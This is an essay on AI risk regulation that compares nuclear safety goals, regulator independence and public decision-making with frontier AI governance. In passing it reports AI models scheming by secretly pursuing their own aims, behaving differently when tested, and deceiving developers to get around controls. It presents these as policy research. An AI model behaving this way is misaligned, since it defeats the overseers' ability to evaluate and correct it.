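Farmer's criterion would allow 400 reactors to cause an average of fewer than four deaths a year. Holding AI to the same total would limit the risk of extinction to about 1 in 2 billion a year, given a world population of 8 billion. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to large accidents, which would make extinction count almost 100 times as heavily. Neither rule includes the people who would never be born, or the loss of everything that survivors of a smaller disaster could rebuild.

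The NRC doesn't use its objectives to license individual plants, and it wrote them for disasters much smaller than extinction, so treating 5 in 10 million as permission to run a risk of extinction would misuse the figure. It is better used to show that a risk is too high, because if AI fails this test, it would fail one suited to extinction by more.

### Why AI is harder to assess than a reactor

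Even 21,000 reactor-years have left the core damage frequency uncertain, and AI has no comparable record. Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought these systems to a mass public. By the rule that statisticians apply to reactors, surviving four years shows only that the rate of extinction is below three in four years. Showing that it was below 5 in 10 million a year would take:

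3 ÷ 5/10,000,000 = 6 million years

If an AI failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Smaller AI accidents could provide evidence, as they did for reactors, but only about the kinds of failure that start small.

There is no agreed calculation to replace the missing record. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a blueprint for regulation that OpenAI published in June. It points out that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control or even a model's usefulness for making weapons. Under the blueprint, the government's AI testing centre would develop the methods later, together with the companies it was measuring.

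AI-assisted cyberattacks are easier to model than loss of control over AI, because researchers have records of past cyberattacks but no relevant history for loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues describe work in which researchers broke nine kinds of cyberattack into steps, estimated how much AI helps at each step and combined the results, much as nuclear analysts multiply probabilities along the branches of an event tree.

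Developers can measure how models behave in tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. A developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk, but the test result isn't a yearly chance of catastrophe. To calculate that chance from the result, somebody would have to know how often people will use the model, how often scheming leads to serious harm and how often safeguards catch it.

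Deliberate attacks make the calculation harder still. The NRC could leave sabotage out of its safety goals, but AI regulators can't leave out deliberate misuse, because help with weapons is one of the main dangers that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover. Attackers look for the weakest safeguard, so past failure rates may not predict future ones. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, a problem nuclear engineers didn't have with equipment such as valves. Under the FRONTIER Act, it is a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

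An AI system also has no site boundary, and Koessler and colleagues think a limit on AI risk may have to count harm anywhere in the world. Nobody can reduce the danger by building further from cities, and AI has no equivalent of the evacuation that keeps calculated death tolls low near reactors.

Finally, AI changes quickly. British ministers approved Sizewell B more than four years after the inquiry opened, and the design had changed little by then. In four years an AI company may replace its best model many times. A limit on risk could outlast those changes because it doesn't prescribe particular safeguards. But each new model would need its own assessment against the limit, and a released model may need reassessing if users can give it new tools.

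### What could carry over

These differences are mostly reasons not to copy the numbers. The strongest parts of the nuclear precedent are rules about who judges a risk and how, and several of these rules matter more when the evidence is poor.

The clearest nuclear lesson for AI is to separate regulation from promotion, because separation guards against bias on uncertain questions, and AI safety questions are largely uncertain. The FRONTIER Act would put its main regulator inside the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the role to the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's laboratories and has AI research programmes.

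The FRONTIER Act requires private verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, but each developer would hire its own verifier. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early AI audits the developer chose and paid the assessor, and could sometimes block publication of the results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking itself at first and approve private firms later, because there is no independent market for it yet. Congress gave the NRC its own research office for a similar reason after the emergency cooling dispute.

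A legislature could also adopt the two-tier rule from the backfit cases, with a minimum level of protection that applied however profitable the model was. A numerical limit would make the minimum harder to weaken, but the rule can work without one. Congress might, for instance, bar companies from deploying a model until independent testers have tried and failed to get substantial help from it with a biological weapon. Officials could still let cost influence the minimum they set, as the Union of Concerned Scientists warned about the NRC.

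Publishing the reasoning behind a risk estimate helps even when the estimate is wrong, as it did when Lewis's panel reviewed the Reactor Safety Study. AI developers that publish a capability threshold should therefore explain why they chose it, including how many attackers they assume and how many they expect to stop. Some details would help attackers, and the FRONTIER Act lets companies withhold material to protect security or trade secrets. The more a company withholds, the more the public has to rely on outsiders who have seen the full version.

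The case for a parliamentary vote on acceptable risk is stronger for AI than it was for reactors. A reactor accident mainly threatens one region, and parliaments could plausibly leave the details to experts once they had decided to have nuclear power. Accepting some chance of extinction affects everyone's right to life, and engineering knowledge doesn't help anyone decide whether to accept it. The FRONTIER Act would move the decision further from elected legislators. For reactors, Congress left the meaning of "adequate protection" to a public commission whose members the Senate confirms. The Act would leave "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" largely to private firms licensed by a commerce official.

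Legislators could instead vote on the limit and on how confident a regulator must be that a model meets it. They would have to rely on poor estimates, as would anyone else who made the decision, but a public vote would make it harder to pretend that the estimates had settled the matter.

Outsiders are the hardest to include. American intervenors exposed real weaknesses in reactor safety, and an AI regulator could give independent researchers a similar right to see evidence and question a developer's staff. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for panels that would let the public help set the criteria. But most of the people at risk live in countries with no frontier developers. The Espoo committee took the view that even a very improbable disaster can oblige a government to consult its neighbours. For AI, that would mean consulting the whole world. States could more realistically agree on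 a common limit, as the EU began to do for large radioactive releases, though they would first need a shared way to check it.

### The risk of too much caution

People who think nuclear regulators have been too cautious draw a different lesson, that an AI regulator could delay the discovery of new medicines and nobody would know who had died as a result. Koessler and colleagues argue that capability thresholds can be too strict because they are based on whether a model could cause a disaster, not how likely it is to.

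The possible benefits are large enough to matter even beside a risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AI prevented 1 percent of those deaths, the average person's yearly risk of death would fall by:

600,000 ÷ 8.2 billion = about 1 in 13,700

That is more than the superforecasters' estimate of the extinction risk (1 in 20,500) and much less than the experts' (1 in 2,600). Someone who cared only about their own chance of dying this year might therefore accept the risk at the superforecasters' estimate but not at the experts', whereas a rule that left out the benefit would prohibit it at either estimate.

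The calculation treats extinction as no worse than 8.2 billion separate deaths, which most people would dispute. It also assumes that we can't have the benefit without the danger. A utility that doesn't build a reactor gets no electricity from it, but a society that holds back the most dangerous AI systems can still use others to look for medicines. A reactor that opens five years late has lost five years of output, but if people use a five-year delay in AI to make the systems safer and halve the risk of extinction, the wait may well be worthwhile. The critics' argument is strongest against rules that slow down ordinary AI products without reducing any catastrophic risk.

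The nuclear evidence doesn't fully apply to AI either. Critics of reactor regulation can argue with hindsight that the rules were too strict, because Western plants killed few people over several decades. Nobody can yet make that argument about frontier AI, which has no comparable record.

### Whether anyone may authorise the risk

Others think looking for a tolerable level of risk is a mistake, because no regulator, parliament or majority has the right to risk everyone's life. People who live near a reactor can move away, claim compensation or vote for a government that will close it, but nobody could do these things after an extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done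 safely. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, asks governments to agree on AI risks that are unacceptable everywhere.

The German ruling on experiments at CERN offers some support for this view. It required that current knowledge completely rule out an "apocalyptic" disaster. The physicists could argue from well-tested theory that a disaster would not happen. AI developers have no such theory, and many experts in the field put the chance of disaster at several percent.

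The same court objected in Kalkar that a demand for zero risk would rule out almost any technology. Many kinds of biological research, for example, could conceivably lead to a pandemic that killed everyone. A ban on certain AI systems in one country might also leave them to developers elsewhere, who could be less careful. These are good reasons not to ban every activity that could conceivably cause extinction, but they are weaker objections to a ban on AI systems whose own developers can't show that they could control them.

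A strict regulator might have the same effect as a ban. If developers had to show that the risk of extinction was below 5 in 10 million a year, none could do so with present methods, and the regulator would have to refuse every application. The remaining dispute would be over who decides when development can go ahead. A regulator on the nuclear model would issue a licence once the evidence convinced its experts, but under the 2025 statement the public would also have to agree.
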